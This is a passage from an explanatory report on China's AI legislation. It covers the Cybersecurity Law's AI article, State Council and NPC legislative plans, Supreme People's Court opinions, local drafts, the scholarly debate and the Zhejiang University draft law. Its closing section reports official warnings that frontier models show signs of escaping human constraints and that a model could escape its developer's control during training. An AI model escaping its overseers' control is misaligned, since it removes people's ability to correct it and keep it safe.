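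Police cases have the same limitation. In November 2026 the public security ministry publicized ten cases of AI-made rumors, which Global Times described in *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). One person, surnamed Ma, had used AI to make a fake video of a glass-bottom bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie. Police took criminal measures against Ma because the false video caused panic and disturbed public order. The case was about the rumor, although a label might have prevented the panic.

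### AI in the Cybersecurity Law and the "AI Plus" opinions

The legislature passed a provision on AI in 2025 as part of an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which was among the 23 new bills in its plan. The legislature first reviewed the amendment in September, and the version for the second review in October added an article on AI. Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, called it a "provision of principle" in remarks carried by the state broadcaster CCTV. The NPC Standing Committee adopted the amendment in October, and it took effect in January 2026 with the AI provision as Article 20.

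As Wang described the draft, the article commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building AI infrastructure. It also calls for better ethical norms, closer monitoring and assessment of risks, and stronger safety regulation. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that lawmakers wanted to balance development and security. None of these measures creates the permit system, list of high-risk uses or rule on who pays when AI causes harm that the scholars' drafts of an AI law had included.

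The article may still matter to regulators, because they can now cite a national law that specifically calls for AI safety regulation when they write new rules. It is unclear how far they can rely on it, because it states a principle without specifying what companies must do.

The State Council repeated its softer wording that August in a policy document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the "AI Plus" opinions. The document sets out how China should spread AI through the economy and society. Its targets for new smart devices and AI agents are a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Point 13 calls for better AI laws, regulations and ethical codes, and for legislative work on AI's "healthy development". It also calls for improvements to security assessment and filing, which chatbot companies already had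 to complete.

The opinions are policy rather than law, and they give no title, drafter or deadline for an AI bill. The sentence on legislation appears in the same point as public funding, government procurement and long-term investment in AI. This placement fits the view that the State Council saw legislation partly as a way to promote the industry, although the document does not link this to the change in the May plan.

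## The return of comprehensive legislation in 2026 and the debate over it

The State Council used stronger language on AI legislation in 2026 but did not return an AI bill to its legislative plan. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Justice Minister He Rong told reporters in March, during the NPC's annual session, that the government would speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields that year, but he did not promise a bill.

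The State Council published its plan on May 11. It calls for the government to 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The equivalent sentence in the 2025 plan had neither "accelerate" nor "comprehensive". The same passage calls for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and other things that all AI depends on, and on important uses of AI. The State Council therefore wants a broad law and narrower ones at the same time, and ministries could make progress on the narrower ones before the broad one is ready.

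The annex to the State Council's 2026 plan has 14 numbered bills and 28 prepared for submission, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). None is about AI, whereas the 2023 and 2024 plans listed an AI law by title. The radio and television law and the pharmacist law, which were listed next to the AI law in 2023, are still there. None of the 24 numbered administrative regulations is about AI. The closest is a revision of the rules on internet information services, which the CAC is drafting with the industry and public security ministries.

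The NPC Standing Committee's plan came out the same day. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes its clause on AI, which calls for research and drafting first, then deliberation as circumstances allow. The clause barely differs from those in the 2024 and 2025 plans.

On July 31, Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said it would speed up the legislative process for the 人工智能法, or "AI law", as Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. The State Council had dropped that title in 2025. Jiang also called for closer monitoring of risks and a response to AI's effects on jobs and income distribution, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

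On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke of "foundational and comprehensive" legislation that would form the main framework of China's AI rules. "Foundational" suggests a law that narrower rules would build on. Wang Hongyu of the legislature's drafting staff had described a similar law in 2024, a general one limited to basic questions. Neither NDRC official gives a date or names a drafting agency in the published accounts. Jiang mentioned the law alongside plans for research, applications and new companies, which fits the view that the government sees it partly as industrial policy.

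The NPC Standing Committee ended its next session on November 6 without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists what the committee did adopt, including laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. The committee also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The adopted texts included a revised Water Law, which had been fifth on the State Council's numbered list in May, so a bill in that tier could become law within six months of the plan.

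### Courts, cities and regulators fill the gap

Cheng Zijiao's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, points out that judges cannot turn a case away just because no statute covers it. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of opinions on AI disputes, its first set of rules for such cases. The opinions tie liability to control, so whoever can manage a risk has the duty to do so.

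The court's research director, Zhou Jiahai, explained that the law cannot expect providers to check each chatbot answer in advance because they cannot foresee every prompt. But if a chatbot invents a malpractice conviction for a real doctor, the provider must take the necessary measures once the doctor notifies it. If the provider holds records that the doctor needs as evidence and refuses without good reason to produce them, a court may accept what the doctor says they would prove. A victim of a fake sexual video can also ask for an order to stop it before the trial ends, if waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster 央视新闻 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the Civil Code already provided for such orders.

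This is more lenient toward providers than the interim measures for generative AI, which make them responsible as producers of content. A company can therefore have stricter duties to the regulator than to a person its chatbot has defamed. Under the opinions, courts may also find developers not liable if they give away open-source code and disclose its functions and risks. Training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public generally does not infringe anyone's rights if the use is reasonable and the person has not clearly refused. That rule concerns privacy and does not settle whether training on copyrighted books is lawful.

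For accidents involving driver assistance, Shen says the driver, manufacturer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if no one can work out the shares. On August 25 the legislature received a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would set up a safety system for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). The bill was sixth on the State Council's numbered list, with the Ministry of Public Security named as drafter.

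Local legislatures are busier still. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022. By mid-October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had drafts at the first-review stage, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third review, according to Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026). Guangdong province and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. All of these are regulations to "promote" AI, but they also collect national duties such as safety assessment, filing and labeling, and add some of their own:

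- Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions that may affect people's rights in fields such as health care, finance and justice.
- Hangzhou's draft would require officials who use AI in public decisions to disclose its basic logic and main parameters. It also aims to prevent employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.
- Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain.

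Hangzhou's draft proposes flexible supervision that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data, according to Huang Jiahuan's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026). The city can tell its own officials to be lenient, but it cannot amend the Copyright Law or stop an author from suing.

Regulators have also continued to write rules for single uses of AI. *Outlook* cites the interim measures on human-like AI interaction services and trial measures on the ethics review of AI. Both are departmental rules, so they have the same limits as the generative AI measures.

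### What a national law would add

By 2024 support for faster AI legislation had become the mainstream view among Chinese legal scholars, according to the editors' note to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The editors added that the law's aims, structure and detailed rules were still in dispute. Much of the debate is therefore about when to pass a law and what to put in it.

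Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants targeted rules first and a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi told Legal Daily that the uses of AI differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, lawmakers can learn what works from court cases and local experiments. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law supports the concern about vagueness, because it covers the whole field and gives companies no specific duty. The standard used for chatbot filing, which covers only one kind of service, specifies how many test questions they should write.

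The weaker part of Zhi's case is the test for when to legislate. Zhi says lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how current regulation works. These conditions are sensible, but AI changes so quickly that someone could always argue that lawmakers do not understand it well enough yet. Zhi lists priorities for the next three to five years but sets no date for the law.

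Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told the same newspaper that legislation should concentrate on a framework with two parts. One would direct the whole industry's attention to important social values and rights, and the other would set out who decides each matter and by what procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines the two scholars' answers in English, which makes this difference in emphasis hard to see.

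The objection about vagueness only partly applies to Dai's proposal, because a rule on which agency decides can be precise and can outlast several generations of models. The proposal would also meet a need, since the agencies that jointly issue AI rules can agree on a division of labor but none can impose one on the others.

The advocates' best argument is that the current rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy. Zhi agrees and wants algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move from departmental rules to a higher level in due course. A law would remove the doubt about whether the CAC may run a filing system that works much like a permit. A State Council regulation could also do this, and could cover filing alone, but the 2026 plan does not list one.

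Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the same academy as Zhi, argues for a dedicated AI law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang thinks China's scattered provisions lack a common purpose, so they leave some things unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang would make trust in AI the law's central aim. In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu and Zhang had criticized rigid regulatory methods and uncertainty about who the regulators were, and proposed general provisions followed by specific ones.

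The existing rules support both of Wang's complaints. A company with a companion chatbot has to consider the measures on generative AI, labeling and human-like interaction, and possibly the older rules on algorithms and synthetic media. A company that trains a powerful model without offering it to the public falls outside the generative AI measures. But a new statute would reduce duplication only if it merged the procedures, and if it left the existing rules in place, companies would have another set of rules to follow.

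Liability has been a somewhat weaker argument for a national law since September. *Outlook*'s interviewees want such a law to state that AI is not a legal person and to divide responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use it. The Supreme People's Court has now partly answered how responsibility should be divided. But as Shen explains, the court's opinions base liability on fault, so a provider that has done nothing wrong does not have to pay. Lawmakers would have to change the law if they wanted victims to recover money without proving fault.

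There is also a case for national rules on users' rights. If Jiangsu adopts its draft, people there could demand an explanation that people in a neighboring province might not be able to get. The generative AI measures do not give users a right to such an explanation.

Sceptics worry most about harm to industry. Xu and Zhang warn that treating too many questions as matters of security could harm innovation. An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), argues that demands for early, strict and blanket regulation come from anxiety about risk and ignore differences between systems and uses. According to Shen, the same fear of obstructing industry caused the most argument during the drafting of the court opinions. Shen responds that clear rules, like a seat belt, let companies move faster.

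Filing requirements already heavily burden small firms, so China's experience so far does not show that going without a comprehensive law keeps costs low. Such a law could increase or reduce that burden, depending on its content, so the cost argument is stronger against a strict law than against having a law at all.

### The Zhejiang University draft

Scholars at Zhejiang University tried to meet these objections in a draft AI law they released on September 24, 2026. It has 99 articles in eight chapters, cut from 174 articles over five rounds of revision. The team visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Like the scholars' drafts of 2023 and 2024, this one has no official standing.

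Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, says that AI's risks come from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it thinks and what people ask of it. The draft grades each separately:

| Dimension | What assessors consider | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Autonomy, access to tools, power to change digital or physical surroundings | Assistance, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
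| Cognition | Accuracy, handling of unusual inputs, explainability, conditions for human takeover | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled |
| Task | Rights affected, severity, number of people, whether the harm is reversible | Low, general or high impact |

An AI that reads medical scans may sort thousands of routine images quickly but reason poorly about a rare disease. Under Sun's approach, a hospital could use it for the routine work but should not leave the difficult diagnoses to it. A system that performs badly could be moved to simpler work instead of being taken out of use. The draft presumes that tasks have a high impact if they affect life and health, personal freedom, education, employment, social security or law enforcement. It bans some uses whatever their grade.

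The Academy of Social Sciences' draft put higher-risk AI on a permit list. Sun argues that a list is too crude because a system in an acceptable category may still be unfit for a particular job. The Zhejiang draft calls for assessing each version in its actual use and setting, and reassessing it when the system or the task changes.

The drafters also wanted to protect users' rights. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) lists three questions the draft is meant to answer: whether a company may train on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a model's errors, and how the victim of an AI face-swap can gather evidence and seek a remedy. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

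It is less certain that small firms would gain. Matching duties to the task should help a start-up whose product performs a harmless task. But a start-up that updates a medical tool every month could face repeated assessments, with fewer staff to handle them than a large competitor. Much would depend on which changes trigger a new assessment.

Sun acknowledges that the draft still needs a way to test cognitive maturity, a definition of how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and a link between assessment results and existing liability rules. Without the first two, a regulator could not apply the grades consistently. The draft shows that a comprehensive law can contain more than empty principles, but its omissions give some support to Zhi's view that lawmakers do not yet know enough.

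### Warnings about loss of control

Some official warnings now go well beyond harmful content. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay was about global AI governance, so it is only indirect evidence of support for a Chinese AI law.

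In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His concerns included political rumors, espionage and AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems. Such a system could include a law, or it could consist of monitoring, technical standards and departmental rules.

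The warnings strengthen one argument for legislation. The generative AI measures exempt training and internal use, but a model could escape its developer's control during either. The Zhejiang draft would cover research and testing as well as deployment, and its top grade for ability is autonomous execution. Departmental rules could not create a permit for training the most powerful models, and the published accounts of the NDRC's statements do not mention one, though they do mention safety standards for AI's whole life cycle.
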